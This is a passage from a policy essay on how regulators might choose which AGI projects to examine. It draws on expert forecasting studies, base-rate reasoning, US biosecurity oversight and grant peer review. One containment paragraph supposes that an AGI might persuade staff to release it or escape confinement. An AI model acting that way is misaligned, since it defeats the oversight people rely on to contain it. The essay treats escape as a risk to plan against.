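Independent experts may be less biased but no more useful. In another test, 137 oncologists each forecast five cancer trials in their own specialty. Their average forecast was 34% and 40% of the trials succeeded, so they were roughly right overall. But they could hardly tell which trials would succeed (their AUC was 0.52), and pooling their forecasts lowered the AUC to 0.43. The sample of trials was small. Practice doesn't seem to help much either. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* describes an experiment with 148 experts, some of whom first forecast five finished trials and learned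 how well they had done. Those who got this feedback were no better than the others at forecasting trials that were still running.

### Experts who pick winners

Other experts are good at telling likely successes from likely failures. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, studied a Canadian programme that assessed new product ideas for inventors. An analyst typically spent five to seven hours on an idea, rated it on 37 criteria and gave it an overall grade after a group discussion. Of 559 ideas assessed between 1989 and 1993, 60 later reached the market.

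| Grade | Ideas | Reached the market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 20 | 71% |
| B: promising, but needs more data | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| C: worth a modest effort | 82 | 16 | 20% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 14 | 4% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1 | 1% |

The analysts' AUC was 0.81, but their calibration was poor. They gave grades rather than probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model of their judgements to work out the implied odds of success, which were much too high. The analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones and didn't know how often ideas succeeded in general.

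Even with this good ranking, a quarter of the successes came from ideas graded D or E. The grades predicted success less well in a later sample of 465 ideas, where about 18% of those graded A to C reached the market, compared with 7% of the rest. The analysts also told inventors their grades, which could have discouraged some of them, though other research found this effect was small.

A regulator would have time for such a process, since six hours on each of 119 neolabs would take about 90 working days. But the analysts could compare each invention with a library of earlier ones, and there is no such library of successful AGI projects.

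Success also seems easier to predict in some industries than in others. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied 537 ventures that 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives had judged from short written summaries. The experts hadn't met the founders, and the founders didn't learn what the experts thought, so the judgements are unlikely to have affected how the ventures did. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in software or consumer products.

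Their earlier working paper, *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), measures this effect in 652 ventures at a mentoring service run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ventures that attracted one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach regular sales, a real but small increase on the average of 22.4%. The mentors said only which ventures they wanted to work with and gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked.

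Much of the predictive power came from mentors without experience in a venture's industry, and mentors with doctorates predicted success no better than those without. Scott and colleagues suspect that the skill came from combining the opinions of a large and varied group. It is hard to say which of the industries studied a neolab most resembles. It builds software, where the mentors failed to predict success, but its prospects depend on research, as a drug company's do.

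The most discouraging result comes from a Nigerian business plan competition in 2011 with nearly 24,000 applicants. Twenty trained judges scored anonymous plans that averaged 13,000 words. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with what had happened to more than 2,100 of the firms three years later. Among firms that had passed the first stage, the judges' scores didn't predict survival, employment, sales or profits, even though the firms' outcomes varied. Among the winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile for employment had five times as many employees as one at the 10th.

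McKenzie and Sansone also tried simple statistical models and machine learning with 566 pieces of information about each applicant. A founder's age, sex, ability and line of business had some predictive value, but machine learning hardly improved on that. Their best models typically identified only 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random picks.

An initial screening had cut the applicants to 6,000 before the judges saw any plans. The judges may have been unable to rank the remaining firms because the screening had already removed the obvious failures. Neolabs have been through a similar screening, since investors have already turned down many weaker proposals. Hobbyists haven't, so it is probably easier to compare a neolab's chances of success with a hobbyist's than to compare the chances of two neolabs.

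### Why tiny odds are harder

In all these tests except Tetlock's, between a tenth and a half of the cases succeeded. No AGI project has succeeded yet, which makes forecasts much harder to make and to check.

The 2% estimate for FinalState came from Laplace's rule of succession. If a kind of attempt has succeeded s times in n tries, the rule gives the next one a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

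After 50 failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/52 chance of success, or about 1.9%. The rule gives the same answer whether the failures were attempts to build AGI or to jump to the Moon.

This happens because the rule starts by treating every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which implies only a 0.1% chance that the true rate is below one in a thousand. After 50 failures, that chance is still only about 5%. One participant in the 2012 thread objected to this starting point, and the reader who had used the rule agreed but didn't know where to find a better one.

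A different starting assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose someone thinks the true success rate is somewhere between one in ten and one in ten billion, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. After the same 50 failures, they would put the next project's chance of success at about one in 950, or 0.1%.

We can also use a run of failures to put an upper limit on each project's chance of success without choosing a starting point. The 70 projects active in 2017 haven't produced an AGI. If each had an independent chance p of success, the chance that all 70 would fail would be (1 − p)^70, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.2%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record is still compatible with a chance of about 4% per project. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures, and lowering it to Yudkowsky's two in ten million would take about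 15 million.

Deciding which of two small estimates is right takes even more cases. Suppose one evaluator says that each long shot has a one-in-1,000 chance of building AGI and another says one in 10,000. If 1,000 of them try, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds even if the first evaluator is right, and a 90% chance if the second is. Someone would have to follow about 6,300 projects to decide between the two estimates with less than a 5% risk of error either way. About six of those projects would have built AGI by then if the first evaluator is right.

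Engineers estimate the chance of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, and one could try to estimate an AGI project's chance of success the same way. Suppose a neolab's technique has a 5% chance of working in principle, the company has a 10% chance of making it work if it does, and its money has a 20% chance of lasting long enough. The product is 0.1%. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The method can't make up for poor estimates of the steps, but it is still worth using because it shows people where they disagree.

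### Which past failures to count

The answer also depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate a new project's odds. The reader who gave FinalState 2% had counted about 50 attempts in similar or better circumstances. Someone else pointed to dozens of research programmes, dissertations and businesses, and hundreds each of hobbyist and student projects, all of which had failed. Laplace's rule gives very different odds depending on which cases are counted. The last two numbers below are only illustrative.

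| Past attempts counted | Failures | Estimated chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts that seemed close | 50 | 1.9% |
| Projects active in 2017 | 70 | 1.4% |
| Hobbyist and student attempts as well | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Everyone who ever tried | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The new project is the same in every row. The estimate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Counting each year of work at the 70 projects as a separate attempt gives roughly 200 failures between 2017 and 2020, and a chance of success of about 0.5% per project per year.

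It is hard to estimate an AGI project's chances from past attempts, because a narrow reference class contains too few cases to learn much from and a broad one groups student term projects with DeepMind. Any reference class of past attempts may also be out of date. Every attempt at powered flight failed until the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, and those failures were a poor guide to the next ten years. AGI projects now have far more computing power and better algorithms than those of the 1980s, so judging today's serious projects by old failures probably underestimates them.

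A participant in the 2012 thread also argued that if a successful AGI would have killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record the success, so people can only ever observe failures. A run of failures is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Another participant replied that anyone who knows enough about a risk to correct for this shouldn't be relying on Laplace's rule. That seems right for AGI, because what people know about a project's methods and computers should count for more than the number of earlier failures.

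### Whether a rough ranking is enough

An examiner can allocate scrutiny using a rough ranking of the projects by their chance of success, without exact odds, if every examination takes the same time and every project would do the same harm. The examiner can then start at the top of the list and work down. But we assumed earlier that a leader takes ten times as long to examine as a long shot, so the examiner also needs to know whether the leader is more than ten times as likely to succeed. A ranking alone doesn't show that.

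One LessWrong commenter thought AGI was four to five times more likely to come from a big laboratory than from a small group or individual. This could compare one laboratory with one small project, or all the big laboratories with all the small projects. In the second case, the small projects together have about 18% of the total probability. With three big laboratories and 119 small projects, each laboratory would then be nearly 180 times as likely to succeed as each small project, and the examiner should start with the laboratories.

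If the estimate compares one laboratory with one small project, the 119 small projects would have about 90% of the expected successes, and each hour spent on them would cover more than twice as much probability of success as an hour spent on a laboratory. The commenter probably meant the first comparison, because the comment was about where the final breakthrough would come from. But a regulator who asked experts for such ratios without saying what to compare could easily get a mixture of answers to both.

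Another argument for rough ranking is that an informed observer can see how capable a project's founders are. Yudkowsky argued this after going to some early AGI conferences. He thought the people there were mostly above-average scientists but well below the best-known names in AI, such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He believed the best researchers worked on something else because they understood how hard AGI was, so the field attracted people who didn't understand this. The head of one company's funded AGI project was a creationist, which Yudkowsky thought was incompatible with understanding minds well enough to build one. He claimed only that he could tell very different levels of ability apart, not that he could rank 20 similar candidates.

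Some readers doubted even that. One pointed out that Yudkowsky gave little weight to celebrated AI researchers who thought human-level AI was a long way off, but trusted himself to judge someone's potential after a few minutes of conversation. Another mentioned Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA and also held fringe views about AIDS. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that if the people with the best reputations also seemed cleverest to him, he might just be using the same cues as everyone else.

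The Nigerian results give his argument some support, because a founder's measured ability helped slightly to predict success there. But the argument was strongest when few top researchers worked on AGI. Sutskever, LeCun and Dean now lead neolabs, and nobody could dismiss them as ordinary scientists who don't know how hard the problem is. Visible ability may still separate them from most hobbyists, but it helps much less in choosing between them. Yudkowsky also didn't think weak projects were safe to ignore. He considered each of their researchers harmless alone, but thought that together they were dangerous because they could learn from one another's partial successes. An examiner can't measure that danger by judging the founders one at a time.

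## How biosecurity decides which research to examine

Governments that fund biology also have to find a few dangerous projects among many harmless ones, and much of the harm they worry about depends on an experiment working. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that when US officials checked a few hundred projects on 15 especially dangerous pathogens, only a handful met the criteria for special attention.

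American officials have used two methods to find the few research projects that need scrutiny. They keep a list of organisms and toxins that could do serious harm, and regulate anyone who has them. They also examine proposed experiments, starting with how likely each one is to produce something dangerous.

### Lists of dangerous agents

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains how it works. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decides which agents to list based on how they affect people, how contagious they are, and whether there are drugs or vaccines against them. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent generally has to register, write safety and security plans, and let inspectors in. The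 strictest rules apply to Tier 1, the agents that officials think someone could most easily use to cause mass casualties or similar damage. Laboratories that keep these must also vet their staff and guard the material more closely.

This rule is hazard-based, so a laboratory that keeps Ebola in a freezer has to register even if it never plans a risky experiment. But the list can be quite precise. In 2022 it included a strain of mpox that kills about 10% of the people it infects, but not the milder strain behind that year's outbreak.

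Lists of regulated pathogens work badly for new diseases. Health officials told the GAO that listing SARS-CoV-2 would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law let officials waive those duties for 60 days at most, so they had to choose between slowing the response and leaving some research on the virus outside the programme.

A regulator of AGI projects would have the same trouble with a list of dangerous techniques, because a neolab's new technique wouldn't be on it. The tiers are easier to copy, since they depend on what a laboratory holds rather than on what it might achieve. A regulator could require a company to closely guard a model that can break into hospital networks, even if the company had no prospect of building AGI.

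### Reviewing the experiment

In 2012, scientists published two experiments in which they altered bird flu so it could spread between mammals. Two years later, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, identified 21 projects with experiments that had to stop.

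A framework from the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause in 2017. It applied to research on an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent and that could probably spread widely and cause serious disease. The review had four steps:

1. The agency considering a grant decided whether the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
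2. If it was, the agency sent the proposal to a group of experts from across the department.
3. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could cope with an accident.
4. The group made a recommendation, which the agency was free to reject.

The framework left out pathogens found in nature, along with disease surveillance and vaccine production.

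The experts saw only what the agencies sent them, so the first step determined which research they examined. By September 2022 they had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and both went ahead. The experts were willing to approve the third with extra precautions, but the NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

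Scrutiny had a large marginal effect in that third case, because the researchers kept their project but removed the dangerous part. Someone reviewing an AGI project could ask, for example, whether a company can answer its research question without a system that can rewrite its own training code.

### What the auditors and advisers found

Three reviews in just under five years could mean that few researchers propose such experiments, or that agencies fail to refer them. The GAO concluded that the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The framework never defined "reasonably anticipated", which one expert told the auditors could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, but the institute that had referred all three proposals had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a proposal if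 in doubt.

The department also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, partly because some staff had received threats. The GAO accepted the need for privacy but wanted the department to publish the reviewers' areas of expertise and explain how they applied the criteria. The department agreed with one of the GAO's three recommendations and took no position on the other two.

NSABB (2023), the national biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the framework and older policies on *dual-use* research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. It considered the framework's definition too narrow because it covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A researcher could make a mild virus much deadlier, or a deadly one moderately contagious, and still avoid review. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine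 work.

A standard like "reasonably anticipated" would be even harder to apply to AGI than to biology, where reviewers can compare a new proposal with earlier experiments on related viruses. If the standard meant "more likely than not", it would exempt even the leading project if that project had a 20% chance of success. If it meant "at least a 1% chance", a regulator would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and nobody has shown that they can do that for AGI projects.

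### From review to prohibition

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. It merged the framework with the dual-use policies and set up two categories of research. Institutions and funding agencies would oversee most of the research, and the most dangerous experiments would also need a review by a federal department. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it much clearer, but regretted that the public wouldn't get detailed information about the risky research.

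The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, and added a list of outcomes similar to those in earlier policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the earlier policies hadn't covered.

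The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. It says an NIH official flagged 172 more awards of all kinds for possible suspension. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct link to altering a pathogen.

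How many projects each rule affected depended heavily on its wording:

| Rule | Projects affected |
|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | 21 |
| Framework of 2017, to September 2022 | 3 |
| Executive order of May 2025 | 40, with 172 more awards flagged |

These counts aren't strictly comparable, since the two pauses stopped ongoing work, while the framework mostly concerned new grants. But changes in the research alone can hardly explain the difference between three and 40. A regulator that announces it will examine "dangerous AGI projects" has said very little about how many it will examine.

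### The rules in December 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July, over 14 months after the order. It prohibits federal funding for biological-agent research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, and recreating one that is extinct. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding, but a single independent body must review it first.

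The policy describes itself as a move from lists to a risk-based approach, and it covers every biological agent. It defines "potential" to mean that experts must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but it still doesn't set a numerical threshold. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

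If a rule for AGI also used the word "seeks", it would cover any project that set out to build a dangerous AGI, and nobody would have to estimate the project's odds of success. Under the "non-trivial likelihood" test alone, FinalState would be exempt, and so would each of a thousand neolabs that experts thought highly unlikely to succeed, even if one of them would probably succeed. But a rule based on aims is easy to avoid, because a founder can stop using the term AGI and say that the company builds tools for scientists.

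The policy isn't fully in place yet. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already flagged will stay paused until both exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance on the policy, so the 2025 suspension probably still applies to the flagged projects.

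The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead. The long pause supports part of this complaint, because harmless projects have to wait as long as dangerous ones. A government that stopped every AGI project until it had worked out how to sort them would also delay many companies making useful software, though people who expect AGI to kill everyone might accept that delay.

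The rules also bind only institutions that take federal money, which must check all of their life sciences research and report risky work that other funders pay for. The policy merely encourages other institutions to do the same. Funding-based rules cover a good deal of American biology, but they would cover few AGI projects, because private investors fund most of the large ones and hobbyists pay for their own computers.

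### Researchers who judge their own work

Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher is the first to decide whether a project is dangerous, and must confirm the answer in writing. The researcher's institution then certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it again. It makes sense to start with researchers because they understand their own experiments best, but they also have a reason to rate the risk low. A researcher who says a project is dangerous has to write a risk assessment and a safety plan with the institution, then wait for a review that should take up to 90 days. If the reviewers decide that the work falls under the ban, it gets no federal money.

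The policy therefore lets the review body audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, but sets no minimum. By the earlier formula for random inspections, even a 25% rate deters cheating only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. If auditors recognise only half of the false answers, the penalty must be more than seven times the gain. Under the policy, violators lose their current federal funding and can get no more for up to five years. That would close many university laboratories but have little effect on a company with private investors.

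Audits can also catch honest mistakes, which penalties don't deter. A researcher may sincerely underestimate the chance of a dangerous result, just as the trial investigators in the previous section overestimated their chances of success.

AGI founders have a further conflict, because they may tell investors that success is close and regulators that it is remote. A regulator could ask for the documents a company shows its investors. If a neolab raised $500 million by promising a self-improving system within two years, it could hardly claim on a safety form that such a system was highly unlikely, unless it admitted to the regulator that the promise was exaggerated.

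Biosecurity rules also cover unexpected results. If a federally funded experiment turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule would suit AGI projects well. If staff had to stop and report it when their system did something they didn't think it could do, nobody would need to know in advance how likely an unpromising project was to succeed.

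### Screening orders for DNA

Biosecurity also checks nearly everyone with little effort, by screening DNA orders. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. In 2009 some of those companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes in The Scientist. Members check the sequence and the customer, keep records, and follow guidelines for reporting suspicious orders to the authorities.

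Most DNA orders need only the automatic check. If the sequence resembles one of concern or something about the customer looks suspicious, an employee can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and the supplier can refuse the order. "Sequences of concern" at first meant those from regulated pathogens and toxins. The 2024 federal rules also asked suppliers to try to screen for other sequences known to make organisms harmful, according to questions and answers published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

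The cost of reviewing flagged orders depends mostly on how many harmless ones the software flags. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people who want to do harm. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders. Employees then have to review about 1,009 orders, fewer than one in 100 of them malicious. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, the total is about $101,000 a year, or about a dollar per order received. If the software wrongly flags 5%, the cost rises to about $5 per order. Reviewing every order by hand would cost $100 per order.

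For years the US government only recommended screening for nucleic acid synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to President Biden's executive order, which made screening a condition of federal research funding. Trump's order of May 2025 overturned that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, agencies were told to revise or replace the framework.

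The NIH issued guidance on the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 13 November 2026. According to Harvard Medical School, by 13 July 2027 federally funded researchers must buy DNA only from suppliers that follow the policy. The deadline for benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, is 11 October 2027. The earlier funding conditions remain in force until the new policy fully applies.

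These rules bind only people who take federal money, so a privately funded customer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. This gap is serious because someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek a government grant. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to close it. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

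For AGI, the nearest equivalent would be for cloud companies to check customers who rent a lot of computing power. As with DNA, a few suppliers could do this for thousands of customers. But a DNA supplier can learn a good deal about what a customer could make from the sequence in the order, whereas an order for 1,000 chips for a month looks the same whether the customer wants to design drugs or build AGI. The cloud company would have to rely much more on who the customer is, or look at what the customer runs, which many businesses would refuse to allow. And a programmer with a home computer, like a laboratory with a benchtop machine, doesn't need to place an order. The new DNA policy covers sales of benchtop machines, but nobody could sensibly screen every buyer of a gaming computer.

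### Ranking a thousand biological tools

The same sorting problem arises with AI programs that help biologists design proteins or predict how a virus will change. Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) notes that these tools could speed up drug and vaccine work that once took years, but that people could also use them to develop new pathogens. The 2026 policy doesn't ban research done purely on computers, unless it involves foreign countries or organisations of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials from several agencies will monitor this research instead.

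RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rank AI-enabled biological tools in their Global Risk Index of 2025. They found more than 1,000 and kept only the 57 that were state of the art and could help with some step towards a biological weapon. According to Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index assesses each tool on how much its capabilities would help someone misuse it, how mature it is, and how easy it is to get. Thirteen of the 57 were in the top tier, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to use.

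The filtering and scoring reduced the list to about 1% of the tools found. An AGI regulator could sort 119 neolabs in a similar way, with a quick filter followed by a closer assessment of those that pass. But the filter removed roughly 19 of every 20 tools before anyone scored them, so it would have excluded a dangerous tool that didn't count as state of the art. An equivalent filter for AGI projects would remove most of those unlikely to succeed.

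The scores also apply to tools that already exist, so an assessor can check whether a tool is available and test what it does. No one can test an AGI that a project hopes to build in 2031, so the approach would suit a neolab's by-products much better. A regulator could score its released models, code and published methods without judging whether the company will ever reach AGI.

Manlangit and colleagues also note that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed in its final stage. This is prudent, because attackers could use a public ranking to choose which tools to download. But it also keeps outsiders from easily checking whether the ranking is right, and developers of similar tools can't learn from it. A regulator who ranked AGI projects by danger could tell each company its own score in private, so that the company could respond without the ranking helping thieves choose targets.

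Tools change quickly, so a one-time ranking will soon be out of date. RAND has followed the index with the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

### Containment and past accidents

In biology, a successful experiment causes harm only if the pathogen escapes or someone steals or misuses it. If the chance of that is r, the expected harm is p × r × h, where p is the chance that the experiment succeeds and h is the resulting harm. Suppose an experiment has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous virus, which would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping. The chance of a release is 0.05%. Better locks, filters and training could cut that to 0.005%, even if the experiment were just as likely to succeed. Inspectors of biological laboratories can therefore do useful work without forecasting the science.

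AGI projects also have an r, since a company could keep its system on isolated computers, but nobody knows how low it can go. A system that can reason as well as a person might persuade staff to release it, which a virus can't do. If an AGI could escape whenever it tried, r is close to 1 and p × h is the right formula after all. Containment is also harder because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a laboratory can count its vials and lock them in a room.

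Biologists have also learned from accidents that didn't become disasters. In June 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory because they wrongly believed that a procedure had killed them. A month later, Food and Drug Administration researchers found vials of viable smallpox in a cold room that should not have held them. These lapses renewed concern about safety in the months before the 2014 pause. Both happened at two of the country's best-known public health agencies rather than at an obscure laboratory that inspectors had overlooked.

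## What grant review shows about ranking uncertain projects

Research funders sort tens of thousands of uncertain projects every year, and a few years later they can see how the ones they chose turned out. We can therefore test how well experts rank research that hasn't been done yet.

### Triage at the NIH

NIH sends each grant application to a panel of scientists. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains that at least three panel members write critiques and give the application a preliminary score from 1 (the best) to 9. The panel then usually discusses only the half with the best average scores. After the discussion, every member scores each application, and the average becomes its final score. Applicants in the other half still get the critiques.

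NIH panels now discuss about a third of applications, down from about half. NIH made this change to catch up after a lapse in government funding in autumn 2025 led to the cancellation of over 370 panel meetings, which were due to review more than 24,000 applications (Reed, 2025, *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*). Because strong applications could miss the tighter cut-off, NIH labelled the middle third "competitive but not discussed", according to its *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). NIH can still fund those applications.

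The backlog was supposed to be temporary, but applications kept coming. In September, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended the changes to the round that ends in January 2027. NIH already had more than 35,000 applications for that round, compared with a previous record of 33,640, and the deadlines for small businesses hadn't passed.

In August, NIH also proposed to stop releasing exact scores. Applicants and staff would see only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the next quarter or not discussed. One of NIH's reasons was that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". Another was to give staff more freedom to consider the agency's priorities.

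NIH's middle category would also suit an AGI regulator, because a project could rank too low for a full examination without being declared harmless.

### Whether reviewers agree

If experts rank the same projects differently, they can't all be ranking them well. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

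Discussion brought reviewers into agreement with their own panel but not with other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. A regulator who wants to know how far to trust a ranking of AGI projects should therefore have two groups rank them separately, rather than have one large group talk until it agrees.

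All 25 applications were good ones that eventually got funding, though, and this makes agreement look worse than it is. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, explain why. The usual measure of agreement is

reliability = variation between applications ÷ (variation between applications + disagreement between reviewers).

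If the variation between applications is 1 and the disagreement between reviewers is 2, reliability is 0.33. Among only the best applications, the variation might fall to 0.1. Reliability would then drop to about 0.05, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

In Erosheva and colleagues' analysis of 72 applications to a biomedical programme, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 across the full range of applications, but several estimates for the best applications alone were zero. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise the full-range reliability to 3 × 0.37 / (1 + 2 × 0.37), or about 0.64, which is respectable.

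Reviewers also agree more readily about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the funding cut-off fell between "excellent" and "good", so two reviewers who both liked an application could easily disagree about funding it. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

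It is hard to see what would make reviewers agree more. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, among other factors, were related to how much they disagreed. Most of the effects were small. If examiners ranked 20 well-funded neolabs, the order might depend more on who the examiners were than on differences between the companies.

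### Whether scores predict results

In 2015, Li and Agha tested whether NIH review scores predict what a grant produces. Their paper, included in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, covers 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score, where lower is better. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, careers and institutions. Grants that scored about ten points worse produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. Since these differences remained after the adjustment, reviewers seemed to notice promise that wasn't obvious from an applicant's CV.

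A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. The scores had an AUC of 0.54 for predicting which grants would get more citations than the median, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

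Both results can be right. The average grant in the full sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44 citations. The standard deviation between grants was 574. A difference of 44 is easy to detect across 137,000 grants, but it is almost useless for guessing which of two grants will do better.

Leaving out the lower-scoring applications also makes the scores look less predictive, because it removes most of the differences that reviewers could see. If scores and later output are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, the scores explain 25% of the variation in output. Among the top-scoring fifth, the correlation is only about 0.26, and the scores explain 7%.

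Even Li and Agha had no rejected applications in their sample. Funding itself helps scientists publish, so comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would have made the reviewers look more accurate than they were. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH was systematically rejecting high-potential work, because among funded grants, those with better scores had better results. But about 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, probably because NIH staff had overruled the panel. In that group, grants with worse scores received more citations. Staff had apparently found some good projects that the panels had scored poorly, but it is unknown how many other good projects were left unfunded.

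### Novel proposals

Some of the reviewers' errors are systematic. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. The researchers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

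In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, researchers gave lower scores to grant proposals close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of the problems in work they know well. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower, by a similar amount. Reviewers might be wrong to mark these proposals down, or very novel research might turn out worse on average. The experiment couldn't settle this because it measured scores and not how the research turned out.

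A funder that marks down novelty may miss a discovery. If examiners of AGI projects also mark down novelty, they will underestimate the companies with the most unusual techniques, which may be especially dangerous. Adding more examiners wouldn't help, because averaging their scores reduces random errors but not a bias they all share.

### Drawing lots

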